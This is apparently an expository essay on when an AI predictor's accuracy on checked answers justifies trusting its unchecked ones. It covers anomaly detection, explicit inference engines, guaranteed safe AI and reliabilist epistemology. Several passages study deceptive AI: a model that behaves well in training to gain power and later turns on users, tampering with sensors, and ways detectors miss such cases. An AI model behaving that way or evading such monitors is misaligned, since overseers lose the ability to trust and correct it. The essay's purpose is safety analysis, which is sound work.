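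Investigating the flagged answers also doesn't show what share of anomalies the detector catches, even if the investigators can recognise every anomaly. If they find 950, the detector may have caught 95% of 1,000 anomalies or 50% of 1,900. As with the river and its gauge, two explanations fit the same records but differ on what nobody has seen. To tell them apart, the investigators would have to examine accepted answers too. With the better detector, only about one in 19,000 of these would be an anomaly, and on unchecked queries the investigators might not recognise it.

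Developers can plant anomalies and count how many the detector catches, as in the quirky-model tests. But they have to assume that it catches other anomalies equally well. This is the shared-mechanism argument again, applied to the detector instead of the network. The 2025 results are a reason to doubt that assumption, since the same methods were nearly perfect on arithmetic and no better than guessing on some other tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that using a detector on a real task requires a benchmark that closely resembles that task. Such a benchmark is hard to build for questions whose answers nobody can check.

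A full explanation in ARC's sense might avoid this problem. It would describe which computations lead to the trusted answers, so developers could test a new answer against the explanation without first collecting examples of every kind of failure. That would be a large advantage over existing detectors, but only if somebody can produce such explanations for large networks.

### New but harmless, familiar but wrong

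Suppose a network has accurately predicted a river's level from the rain in the hills for years, and then engineers build a dam. If the network keeps using the same calculation, its answer will be wrong, but a detector will accept it. Accounting for the dam requires a new calculation, which the detector may flag even though the answer is right.

Christiano discussed the problem of harmless novelty in 2022. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, the diamond always appeared on camera because nobody had touched it. When a clever defence later stops a real robber, the diamond appears on camera for a new reason, and a detector might flag this as readily as it would flag a tampered camera.

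David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, expects such false alarms to be common. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he imagines an AI that uses a swarm of tiny robots to defend the diamond against a robber's swarm. He doubts any definition of "the usual reason" could include this defense and still exclude tampering. He suspects even an unfamiliar type of drill might set off the detector.

ARC's proposed solution uses more than one sensor. Suppose a camera watches the diamond and a pressure plate weighs it. When nobody attempts a theft, or the AI stops one, the diamond's presence causes both sensors to give the right reading. A thief, however, has to deceive each sensor separately. Developers could therefore look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet, and accept new causes before that point.

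Matolcsi describes a version that removes parts of the AI's plan and predicts what the sensors would show. Half of a tampering plan may deceive the camera but not the plate, and the detector treats that disagreement as a sign of tampering. If the plan is an honest defence, removing half of it may allow a theft, but the sensors will still agree. Matolcsi objects that the robber may also tamper with the sensors. If the AI's plan protects both sensors, removing half of it leaves one exposed, the readings disagree, and the detector flags an honest defence. He also says that ARC had no concrete method for any of this.

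ARC often studies a simpler problem in which a fast model's answer counts as anomalous if it differs from the answer of a slow, trusted model. The detector has to predict whether the answers differ without running the slow model. This avoids the problem of harmless novelty, since a new method that reaches the trusted answer isn't an anomaly. Matolcsi still doubts that this simplification makes detection feasible. A slow chess program that examines every possible continuation and a fast neural network may often choose the same move, but he can't imagine finding parts of the network that correspond to the steps of the slow search.

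The opposite error is a wrong answer from a familiar mechanism, and it can also involve bad motives. A model that behaves well in training to gain more power later may turn on its users for the same reason. Christiano hopes that a detector could still tell the two cases apart. In training, such a model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it turns on its users, its answers vary with its strategy instead. Matolcsi replies that nobody has shown how to make this distinction without many false alarms. Because a human simulator never changes its method, ARC applies its test to the predicted video instead of to a reporter's answers.

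Distance-based detectors can't flag the network that ignores the dam, because it is doing its usual calculation. But Christiano argues that if developers have a full explanation of why a model's predictions are accurate on the training data, they can predict when changed conditions will make those predictions less accurate. An explanation of the river predictions would depend on water flowing freely from the hills, so anyone who had it and knew about the dam would expect the predictions to be less accurate.

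Somebody still has to find out about the dam. The *Mike's-Eye View* accepts that developers must learn about the outside world from data, and argues that this is safe because nature, unlike a trained network, has not been under pressure to look good to people. But data can be incomplete without being deceptive. The office by the river could have a perfect explanation of how its network calculates the 71% and still not know whether the gauge is faulty on 10% or 20% of days.

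## The proposal to separate the world model from an explicit inference engine

This proposal splits an AI into a *world model*, whose learned components supply hypotheses, probabilities or a simulator, and an *inference engine*, which uses these to produce answers by fixed rules. A programmer writes the inference engine in explicit, readable code, so nobody has to search a network for the mechanism behind an answer. The code handles checked and unchecked queries alike because nothing in it depends on whether anybody will check the answer.

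Suppose a town on the river has a sluice gate, and its world model contains three numbers. The gate will be open on 10% of days. The chance of a flood is 0.8 on a day when the gate is open and 0.05 on a day when it is closed. The engine multiplies and adds:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125.

The same numbers also allow inference in the other direction. Given a flood, the probability that the gate was open is 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64. Anyone can read the three numbers, and an engineer who disagrees with one can change it without retraining anything.

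The sameness premise of the shared-mechanism argument is then true by construction, at least for the engine. How much this strengthens the argument depends on how much of the reasoning the engine does, which varies widely among existing designs.

### How much of the Scientist AI is explicit

As described, the 2025 version of the Scientist AI is close to this proposal, because it separates the world model from the network that answers questions, called the "inference machine". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* justifies the split on the grounds that describing how the world works usually takes far less information than working out the consequences. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but no computer can work out perfect play, and strong play takes a large network. A short world model also needs less data to learn, and people have some hope of reading it.

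However, a trained network can't be read like code. The paper finds that the usual alternative, sampling possible explanations one after another, is often slow and inaccurate. The design specifies the division of labour and the training target, but not how the network calculates each answer.

The two parts are also not fully separate. Weighting a theory requires its likelihood, which is hard to calculate for a realistic theory and is itself an inference problem, so in practice the inference machine may have to estimate it. A theory whose consequences are hard to calculate then tends to lose weight, even if it is true. This can be useful, and the paper compares it to scientists using chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules. But a safety check could miss a danger because the network is bad at calculating with the theory that predicts it.

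The 2026 design of Bengio and colleagues gives one network an even larger role. The averaging over the Explainer's statements is explicit, and users can see the statements, but every probability comes from the Predictor, Q. For the flood question, Q would supply the 0.1, the 0.8 and the 0.05, and could also answer directly. A direct answer of 0.3 would show users that something was wrong, because the explicit average is 0.125, but a match would show only that Q's probabilities were consistent with each other.

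### Language models that write the world model

A *probabilistic program* is code that makes random choices, so each run simulates one way events might go. The flood program chooses whether the gate is open, then whether there is a flood. To take evidence into account, an engine can run the program many times and discard every run that contradicts the evidence, a method called *rejection sampling*. Out of 8,000 simulated days, about 1,000 would have a flood, and the gate would be open on about 640 of those.

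*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a language model should translate sentences into probabilistic programs and leave the reasoning to a general inference routine. A sentence can be a definition of part of the world, an observation or a question, and each kind becomes a different sort of statement in the code. The paper's examples, which include tug-of-war matches and family trees, illustrate the idea but don't measure how well it works.

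Two years later, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, compared such a system with people. Participants read short stories about sports tournaments, then judged how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried and who would win next. For each story, a language model wrote out the relevant background knowledge and turned it into a program, and rejection sampling produced the answers. The system's answers were about as close to the participants' as two groups of participants were to each other. When the same language model answered directly, its answers were generally further from the participants', especially when the stories included new details that other people had made up. It also tended to overreact to surprises, such as a fast runner's single loss. These results measure resemblance to human judgment,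 not accuracy, because the tournaments were fictional and had no true answers.

The programs also show what people can learn by reading the code. One of them multiplies an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3 after an energy drink, and another multiplies it by 0.7 after a shoulder injury. A reader can find these figures immediately, although nobody measured them. Wong and colleagues found mistakes in translation by reading the code. Some programs didn't average the rowers' speeds, although the written description called for it. Many failed to carry an injury over into later matches until the researchers supplied a library of functions for reasoning about time. The system's final check accepted any program that ran and returned an answer.

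*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) has the language model write about a thousand programs for the same problem, since any one of them may be bad. Standard statistical software fits each program to the data and estimates its *marginal likelihood*, the probability that the program gave to the data before being fitted to them. The final answer weights each program in proportion to its marginal likelihood.

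In one test, a user had recorded the weather for 22 days, with rain on eight of them, including the last three, and asked for the chance of rain the next day. Many programs treated the days as independent and gave about 36%. Others accounted for the weather usually being the same as the day before and gave about 67%. The unweighted average of the 960 programs that worked was 57%. The weighted average was 79%, almost entirely because of one program that allowed for dependence over several days.

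On the hardest problem, estimating how much gold different parts of a rod contain, only 71 of the 16,384 programs the language model wrote were usable with the larger dataset. The method also can't give weight to a program that the language model never wrote. Domke shows that if the model rarely writes the programs that fit best, the method needs far more attempts to be accurate. How likely the model is to write each program therefore acts as the prior over programs. People can read the programs themselves but usually can't inspect this prior, because those probabilities are often unavailable.

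The rule for combining programs is also a choice. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to estimates of yearly losses from natural disasters in American counties, using 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. It compared the Bayesian weights with an alternative, *stacking*, which mainly chooses the weights that best predict each county from the others. For inland flooding, the Bayesian method gave one program all the weight, while stacking gave that program 59% and another 41%. Their scores on the test counties were identical to three decimal places. For hurricanes, the two methods selected completely different programs, but their scores were close, at −5.983 and −5.999.

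So the checked answers gave almost no reason to prefer one set of programs to the other. That matters little for predicting losses, but programs that predict losses equally well can still differ on something nobody observes, as the hypotheses about the river and its gauge did. Bhide and colleagues say their experiments don't establish that stacking recovers the true uncertainty.

Murphy's program, the Model Discovery Agent, makes the separation unusually strict, because the language model only proposes models. In one set of tests on simulated neurons, every version of the code received the same proposals and the same recordings. Two versions, both explicit and both applying their rules uniformly, had very different errors on new stimuli after ten recordings of one neuron. The error was 0.38 for the version that allowed for randomness inside the cell, and 7.41 for the one that left out the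 randomness and used a cruder formula to weight the models.

### Fixed formulas for a language model's numbers

A language model can also supply the numbers for a formula that people have chosen in advance. In the system that Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, describe, it lists factors that bear on a decision, such as whether a site suits a charging station for electric cars. It then rates up to 128 combinations of these factors on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Code converts the ratings to percentages and finds a probability p for each factor that fits them. A fixed formula combines the factors:

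P = (p₁ × p₂ × …) / (p₁ × p₂ × … + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …).

The formula assumes that both outcomes start at 50% and that the factors are independent. If two factors each give 0.8, the result is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. But if both factors describe the same fact, the right answer is still 0.8, as with the villagers who copied one another. Anyone can see that the formula assumes independence, but noticing when that assumption fails requires knowledge of the subject.

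To test the probabilities, Feng and colleagues took 350 pairs of conditions and asked which condition in each pair gave an outcome more support, or whether the support was equal. BIRD scored 0.59 against human judgments. GPT-4 scored 0.29 when it reasoned step by step and estimated each probability separately, and guessing would have scored 0.33. Most of the gain seems to come from the structure, because the score was still 0.57 when the researchers replaced the fitted probabilities with a flat 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on which outcome a factor supported.

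BIRD had less of an advantage in choosing between two outcomes. With the older of two language models, it scored lower than ordinary step-by-step reasoning on two of three datasets, in one case by 89.0% to 93.8%. With the newer model, it scored higher on all three, by less than two percentage points each time. Neither kind of test measures calibration.

*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) proposes attaching a probability and a source to every statement in a shared database, but reports no experiments. A security camera deciding whether a visitor is a burglar could take the local burglary rate from the police and the usual delivery hours from a courier company. If the household cancelled an order, one probability would change and the camera would update its answer accordingly.

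Logical rules would keep the probabilities consistent, which language models often fail to do. For example, every cup is a container, so if a vision system gives "cup" 0.9 and "container" 0.6, the code adjusts them. But lowering the first number to 0.6 or raising the second to 0.9 would satisfy the rule, so consistency doesn't show which number was wrong. Soru acknowledges that confidence figures from language models vary with the model and the wording, and need scrutiny.

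| Design | Learned | Fixed | Open to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | The theories, and the network that answers questions | The two-part structure and the training target | The theories, but not the network's calculations |
| Bengio and colleagues | The explanatory statements and all their probabilities | The averaging over explanations | The statements and probabilities, but not how Q arrived at them |
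| Wong and colleagues, 2025 | One program for each story, including its numbers | The sampling routine | The whole program |
| Domke | Many programs, and the tendency to write some more than others | The fitting and weighting | Each program and its weight, but usually not the prior |
| Feng and colleagues | The factors, their ratings, and which factors apply to a case | The formula, the 50% starting point and independence | The factors and their probabilities |
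| Soru | Probabilities taken from text and sensors | Bayes' rule and the logical constraints | The source of each probability |
| Murphy | The candidate models | The fitting, the weighting and the choice of experiments | The equations and their weights |

### Testing an engine

On a small problem, a tester can list every possibility and add up the probabilities. The flood program has only four cases, since the gate is open or closed and there is a flood or there isn't. An engine that samples 1,000 simulated days will typically miss the exact answer of 12.5% by about one percentage point even if it has no bugs, so a much larger error would suggest a bug. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million cases, which is still easy, but 50 give more than a quadrillion.

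For larger problems, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test that doesn't require the exact answer. For an unknown quantity such as the average height of the river, it works as follows:

1. Draw a value at random from the prior.
2. Use the model to simulate a set of data from that value.
3. Give only the data to the engine, and have it return several draws from its posterior.
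4. Count how many of those draws are smaller than the value from step 1. This count is the *rank*.
5. Repeat with new values and new data, and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the engine is correct, the original value and the engine's draws come from the same distribution given the data, so the original is equally likely to have any rank among them. With nine draws there are ten possible ranks, so in 1,000 repetitions each should occur about 100 times, and almost always between 75 and 125. If the engine is overconfident, its draws lie too close together, and the original ranks lowest or highest too often. If it is underconfident, the middle ranks are too common. If its draws are too low on average, the high ranks are too common.

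The test is repeated because a single trial is weak evidence that an engine is correct or faulty. A correct engine can miss the true value when the data happen to be extreme, and a faulty engine whose uncertainty ranges are far too wide will nearly always include it.

However, an engine that ignored the data and returned draws from the prior would pass the test, since the original value also came from the prior. Such an engine is like the forecaster who gives a 20% chance every day without looking at the gauge. Comparing its output with exact answers on small problems would reveal this flaw.

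Mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, a broad class of algorithms for generating programs converges to the Bayesian posterior over programs. A proof of convergence alone doesn't show how close an algorithm is to the posterior when somebody stops it. For a calculation as simple as the flood program, programmers could prove the stronger result that the code correctly combines any three probabilities, apart from rounding.

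None of these methods tests the world model. Talts and colleagues say their method checks only the computation and can't show that the model is rich enough to capture the truth. Its simulated data come from the model itself, so a mistake in the model appears in both the question and the answer. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) ran the rank test on separate calibration data instead. On a simple artificial problem, a network trained only on simulations failed the test, while methods that also used 1,000 calibration cases came close to passing. But calibration cases need known answers, which unchecked queries don't have.

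### A mistake that the engine passes on

Suppose the sluice gate was closed on every day in the town's records, and repairs will keep it open on 10% of days next year. The records show that floods happen on 5% of days with the gate closed. For days with the gate open there are no records, so the language model fills in a number. The true figure is 0.8, but it writes 0.2. The engine returns

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.065.

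Over 1,000 days, the town would expect 65 floods and get about 125. If it had decided to postpone the repairs whenever the risk of a flood was above 10%, it would go ahead when it should have waited.

The engine has no errors, and it passes every test. Listing the four cases gives 0.065 again. Simulation-based calibration would use simulated days on which an open gate causes a flood 20% of the time, so the ranks would be evenly distributed. A proof that the code is correct for any three probabilities holds for 0.2 as well as for 0.8. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated across the recorded days, because each forecast is 5% and floods happen on 5% of those days.

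The sameness premise is true of the engine but not of its inputs. The 0.05 comes from the town's records, while the 0.2 is a language model's guess. A good track record supports the code and the 0.05, but people would need another reason to trust the 0.2.

Unlike a single network returning 0.065, explicit code still lets an engineer see the 0.2 and ask where it came from. It also lets the town find out how much the answer depends on that number. If an open gate never caused a flood, the overall risk would be 0.045, and if it always did, the risk would be 0.145. The repairs could go ahead under a 15% limit whatever the missing number is, but under a 10% limit the town would know that it can't decide without better information about the gate.

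This range depends on the other two numbers being right and the program including every important cause. If the repairs could also wash debris into the channel and the program has no variable for debris, the true risk might be well above 14.5%. A reviewer who checks every line of the program could still miss the omission.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the validity of world models

The guaranteed safe AI programme, set out by Dalrymple and colleagues in 2024, would build this separation into safety decisions. It combines a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. Before an AI acts, the verifier must prove that the action meets the specification according to the world model. In the flood example, the verifier could correctly prove that the risk is below 10%, because its proof would start from the 0.2.

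Critics of the programme therefore concentrate on the world model. The actions that most need checking are those of AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. To predict the effects of those actions, the critics argue, a world model would have to represent the world about as well as the AI does. Building a readable model that good would solve most of the problem, and adding a verifier would be easy by comparison.

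Supporters reply that many safety questions need only a narrow model. Engineers don't need a model of the climate to show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a certain size. The rules of chess are much easier to learn than good play. A model of the rules could support a proof that a chess program won't lose within a certain number of moves, and testers could sample positions to estimate how often the model gets the rules wrong. If a real game contradicted the model, operators could stop the program.

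The reply is convincing for questions with clear boundaries, but sampling protects less than it seems to. Suppose a world model is wrong about one plan in 10,000, and a planner searches a million plans for the one with the best predicted result. The model is wrong about roughly 100 of them, and the planner will tend to pick a plan whose result the model overestimates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls such plans "false treasures" because their value exists only in the model, and proposes to avoid them by keeping the model uncertain where it lacks evidence. Stopping when an outcome contradicts the model also works only if the first such outcome does little harm, and in the town, the first sign that the 0.2 is wrong would probably be a flood.

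Since 2024, researchers have made more progress on writing world models than on validating them. Murphy's program found models that predicted the results of new experiments, often after fewer experiments than its rivals needed, but even an accurate, readable model can be wrong about what causes the results. For one simulated reaction, the program's model had an error of 0.033, within the pass mark of 0.05, while a rival method's error was 0.750. Its formula was the correct one multiplied by three extra factors, including one for acidity, which had no effect on the reaction. Somebody who read the formula to learn what controls the reaction would have wrongly concluded that acidity matters, and might have made bad predictions for acidity levels outside the tests.

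The main tests also used simulators as the source of truth, so they show how well the program recovers a simulator's behaviour, not how well the simulator matches the world. One used virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. American regulators had accepted the original version of that simulator as a substitute for animal trials in early tests of insulin control. This is a good precedent for relying on a world model, but only for a narrow, preclinical purpose. Trials in people can still expose the simulator's mistakes before a treatment is in general use. Many unchecked queries about serious harm have no later stage at which anyone could safely find out that the world model was wrong.

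## What counts as the same procedure

An engine with an excellent record did the calculation that returned 0.065 in the flood example. But the engine was working from a language model's guess, and that combination had no record. Anyone who appeals to a procedure's record has to choose how to describe the procedure, and different descriptions can give very different records.

Philosophers know this difficulty from *process reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Like the shared-mechanism argument, the theory bases trust in a single answer on how reliable the process behind it is in general.

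### One maple tree, many processes

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine that Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and believes that there is a maple nearby. The particular events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has a success rate, and what happened to Smith belongs to countless types. Vision in general is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its leaves is more reliable. Identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction is generally unreliable, but Smith did that too, because a window pane is solid. The *generality problem* is to say which of these types must be reliable for her belief to be justified.

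Conee and Feldman want a general rule for picking the type of process, because deciding that a belief is justified and then picking a type with a matching success rate explains nothing. The rule must also give sensible verdicts, and it can't use types such as "belief based on adequate evidence", which leave the process out. They conclude that no proposed rule succeeds.

Talking about mechanisms instead of processes doesn't help. If someone makes a visual judgement using only black-and-white contrast, the mechanism could be the whole visual system, the part that detects such contrast, or only the active portion of that part. The same question arises for a network and its circuits.

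Some reliabilists classify processes the way people ordinarily describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* cites an experiment in which people watched clips of characters reaching conclusions and mostly chose the same verbs to describe how the characters did it. But these ordinary categories are often too broad. Conee and Feldman note that a quick glance can establish that there is a tree in the yard, but not how many leaves it has.

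Lyons's *Algorithm and Parameters* takes types from cognitive psychology instead. One person may multiply by recalling a table and another by repeated addition, and these are different algorithms even when the answers agree. The type also includes *parameters*, such as lighting or attention, which affect how the algorithm runs. The same algorithm can be reliable on inputs typical of daylight and unreliable on those typical of dusk. This reply applies to AI better than the other existing replies because it separates the function a network computes from how it computes it.

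One statistical proposal is to keep dividing a type as long as the division changes the success rate. Critics reply that the dividing may never settle on a single type, or may end with one type for true beliefs and another for false ones. Very narrow types also cause trouble in an example from Conee and Feldman. Jones counts the notches on an elm leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves with exactly those notches, the narrowest type that describes his process is perfectly reliable, even though his method is nonsense.

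Other philosophers argue that every theory of justification has a version of the problem. Conee (2013) disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem*. The epistemologist Alvin Goldman thinks people can often do without a precise type. If Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots, he can conclude that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. This is enough to predict her next shot from the same spot, but to predict a shot from the far end of the court, he would need to know something about how she throws. Unchecked queries are often more like the shot from the far end.

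People can decide whether to rely on a prediction without solving the philosophers' problem of which type of procedure makes a belief justified, as long as they find a type that predicts errors on the question in front of them.

### Four records for one answer

Suppose a doctor asks a network for a safe dose of a new drug for a newborn baby, and nobody can test the answer before the baby needs the drug. Suppose also that researchers have identified the circuit behind the answer. It takes the adult dose per kilogram and multiplies it by the patient's weight. The network has this record:

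| Description of the process | Checked answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| This network | 10,000 | 95% |
| This network on medical questions | 1,000 | 80% |
| This circuit on questions about doses | 300 | 99% |
| This circuit on questions about doses for newborns | 0 | no record |

All four descriptions fit the answer. Narrower ones tend to be more informative, but they leave fewer cases to count. Even with 30 checked answers, a process with an error rate of 9.5% would get all of them right about one time in 20. An unchecked query also fits at least one description that has no record of checked answers, such as "questions of this kind that nobody can check".

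A narrower description of the procedure makes the equal-accuracy premise of the shared-mechanism argument more plausible but the sameness premise harder to establish. If the procedure is "this network", the sameness premise is trivially true, but there is little reason to expect equal accuracy on every subject. If the procedure is "this circuit on this kind of input", equal accuracy is more plausible, but somebody has to show that the unchecked answer came from that circuit and that the input is of that kind.

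In this case, the doctor can do better than choose among the rows. Newborns clear many drugs more slowly for their weight than adults do, because their livers and kidneys are immature, so the circuit's dose may well be too high. The doctor learns this from physiology and a description of the calculation, and could not have learned it from the percentages in the table.

*Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman 2023) discusses an image classifier that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of possible poses wrong. It identified a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute. Buijsman argues that most accounts of process types can't separate the good cases from the bad ones, because the program follows the same steps in both and its user simply believes the output. He would keep the broad type and measure reliability only over similar inputs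 and conclusions. This works well when similar cases have been checked, but people still need to know which similarities matter. A newborn is much closer in weight to a one-year-old than to an adult, but kidney maturity matters more here.

A language model's procedure can be described in even more ways. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) lists training, filtering, retrieval, tools and prompts among the things a description could include, and holds that people need to fix the description before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer could define the procedure afterward to exclude the failures.

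The same issue affects the Scientist AI. Its Predictor can answer in a single pass through the network or by averaging over the Explainer's statements. Bengio and colleagues call the output Q in both cases, although they describe single passes as potentially incoherent and brittle on unfamiliar inputs. A track record for Q would therefore mix two procedures. If most of the checked answers came from single passes and most of the unchecked ones from the Explainer, the combined figure would be a poor guide to the accuracy of the unchecked ones.

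The person who reads the answer can also be part of the process. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) describes a robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may treat the label as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another.

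### Galileo's telescope

In 1610, Galileo had to convince people that the points of light he saw near Jupiter were moons and not something the telescope had produced. He could point it at a distant building, and anyone could confirm the details by walking closer. After such tests in Venice, nobody worried that a telescope might fail in London. But people could still doubt that it worked on the heavens, because many of his contemporaries thought the heavens were unchanging and fundamentally unlike the Earth.

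Kitcher's *Real Realism* (2001) uses this episode to defend belief in things that nobody can observe directly. Magnus's *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy* (2003) sets out Kitcher's account of how Galileo closed the gap. The telescope showed everyone details, including some in the sky, that only people with very sharp sight could see with the naked eye. Galileo also recorded changes in the supposedly changeless heavens and distributed telescopes, whose users reported increasingly consistent observations.

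Kitcher calls the general form of this argument the *Galilean strategy*. In Magnus's reconstruction, its premises are that a method gives correct answers up to and along the blurry boundary of what people can check independently, and that the usual reasons for thinking this boundary affects the method's reliability are mistaken. The conclusion is that the method also gives correct answers beyond the boundary. The shared-mechanism argument is very nearly the same, with checked questions on one side of the boundary and unchecked questions on the other.

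Kitcher's main opponents are empiricists such as Bas van Fraassen, who thinks it reasonable to remain agnostic about what people can't observe unaided. Anyone can compare a tree with its reflection in a lake, but nobody can see a microbe with the naked eye to compare it with its image under a microscope, so people assume that the image matches.

Magnus thinks the two premises leave a gap, since having no reason to expect failure isn't a reason to expect success. He adds a third premise, which requires a positive reason to think success on checkable matters extends to uncheckable ones. Microscopes meet this requirement. The same microscope, with the same lenses, magnifies both the date on a coin and a microbe. People can also make a series of ever smaller metal grids and track the microscope's performance as the grids become too small to see with the naked eye. They can then use the optical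 microscope to check the electron microscope where their ranges overlap.

But Kitcher also wants to infer that successful scientific theories are true, and Magnus objects. Successful theories don't share lenses or any other material, so he sees no reason to treat them as a single kind whose record carries over from one theory to the next. Kitcher treats the line between observable and unobservable like the distance from Venice to London, as irrelevant until somebody shows otherwise. Magnus answers that people had positive reasons to think the difference between Italy and England didn't matter to optics.

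Two other critics accept much of the strategy but limit what it supports. Egg, in *What Is Kitcher's Real Realist Really a Realist about?*, says that Kitcher needs to specify which parts of a successful theory deserve belief. This is close to asking which part of a network produced its track record. Suárez (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Galilean Strategy, and Representation*, accepts the strategy as grounds for believing that unobservable things exist, but not for believing that theories represent them accurately. This distinction matters for a predictor because a user who asks for the probability of harm needs an accurate number.

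### What would play the part of optics

It is safe to trust a telescope on planets because it works on buildings, for two reasons. People know how lenses bend light, which they can learn on a workbench without looking at Jupiter. They also have no reason to think that a lens treats light from a planet differently than light from a wall.

A network's fixed weights are weaker evidence that it follows the same procedure on every question than a telescope's fixed lenses are, because the same weights may carry out different computations on different inputs, whereas a lens treats all light of a given colour by one rule. Developers would need a counterpart to optics, an account of how the network computes its answers that doesn't come from counting correct ones. They might get this from the system's design or by looking inside the network, for instance with causal abstraction, which tests whether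 a network's internal steps match those of a simpler calculation. They would also need evidence that whatever the computation relies on is still true where nobody can check.

Developers can also copy Galileo's tests along the boundary. They could limit a predictor to documents from before a politician's revealing diary came to light, ask it about the politician's motives, and compare its answer with the diary. Repeated successes would be good evidence that the predictor is reliable in similar cases.

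However, the human simulator from the vault example could also pass these tests, if it is right wherever people can eventually find out what happened. Both of Kitcher's premises would seem true to anyone who hadn't thought of this possibility. But the simulator fails on questions just beyond what people can find out, because its calculation depends on that limit. A telescope's workings, by contrast, don't depend on whether the observer could walk up to the building. The argument therefore needs Magnus's extra premise when it is applied to a network, even if Galileo could have managed without it.

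### When a good record carries over

*Beyond transparency* (2025), which defends a form of reliabilism for algorithms, treats reliability as a tendency to give true answers over an appropriate range of cases, and not merely as a track record. A record supports trust in an unchecked answer under two conditions:

1. The description of the process is fine enough to predict error. Given the description and the circumstances, people can work out when the process will go wrong.
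2. The conditions that make the process accurate also hold for the unchecked query.

The telescope meets both conditions. A simple lens bends blue light more than red, which puts coloured fringes around bright objects. Somebody who knows this expects fringes around Venus as well as a lantern, and doesn't mistake them for part of the planet. The dosing circuit meets the first condition but fails the second, because its rule assumes that patients clear a drug in proportion to their weight. A network fails the first condition if people know only that it is right 95% of the time, and nobody can then say what would have to be true for it to meet the second.

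The Scientist AI's requirement that causal laws not depend on the date covers part of the second condition. Bengio and colleagues describe their assumptions about the meaning of factual questions as empirical premises that still need to be validated.

The office whose gauge fails twice as often as it believes meets the first condition completely. It assumes a fault rate of 10%, so it always puts the chance of a high river at 71% after a "high" reading. If the true fault rate is f and 28% of readings are "high", the right answer is

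(0.28 − f) / (0.28 × (1 − f)).

This gives 86% for a fault rate of 5%, 71% for 10% and 36% for 20%, so anyone can calculate in advance how wrong the office will be at each rate.

The second condition fails. The office's forecasts are accurate as long as 28% of the gauge's readings are "high", but its answer about the river is accurate only if the gauge is also faulty on 10% of days, and it is actually faulty on 20%.

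## Whether trained networks behave like a single Bayesian reasoner

Suppose a network gives a million answers, including 10,000 (1%) that nobody can check, and 5,000 of the million (0.5%) are badly wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, about 50 of them are among the uncheckable answers. But all 5,000 could be among the uncheckable answers, in which case half of those answers would be badly wrong and none of the other 990,000 would be.

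An average error rate is therefore a weak guide to the error rate in a small group of queries. If a share e of all answers are badly wrong and a share u are unchecked, the error rate among the unchecked answers can be as high as e / u. In this example, the overall rate would have to be below one in 10,000 to guarantee a rate below 1% among the unchecked answers. Under the convergence assumption of Bengio and colleagues, more training would eventually achieve this, because e shrinks towards zero while u stays the same. After any finite amount of training, it matters where the remaining errors are. Researchers can look for them in problems small enough to have a known posterior, and in simulations where they know the truth.

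### The amortization gap

A network with limited capacity gets its best average score by being accurate on common queries, even if that makes it less accurate on rare ones. Suppose the office by the river receives 99% of its readings from a gauge that is faulty on 10% of days, and 1% from a gauge that is faulty on 30%. After a "high" reading, the river is high with probability 71% for the first gauge and 45% for the second. If a network is too small to treat the gauges separately and must return one number for both, it gets the best average score by returning 71%, which is almost exactly right for the common gauge but 26 percentage points too high for the rare one.

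Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this kind of error. A variational autoencoder contains a generator, which turns a list of latent numbers into an image, and an inference network, which estimates the latent numbers behind a given image. The inference network has to express its answer as a member of some family of distributions, such as independent bell curves. If p is the true posterior, q the network's answer and q* the best member of the family for that particular image, the total error is

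KL(q‖p) = KL(q*‖p) + [KL(q‖p) − KL(q*‖p)],

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first term is the *approximation gap*, which remains even if a program searches for the best answer to each image separately. The term in brackets is the *amortization gap*, the extra error from using one network for all images. With independent bell curves, the average gaps were:

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
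|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Items of clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the clothing images used in training, a larger inference network reduced the amortization gap from 4.22 to 3.09. On new images, the approximation gap stayed about the same, so the right answers were no harder to express, but the inference networks were worse at finding them, especially the larger one. A network can therefore have the same target for every query and still get closer to it on some queries than on others.

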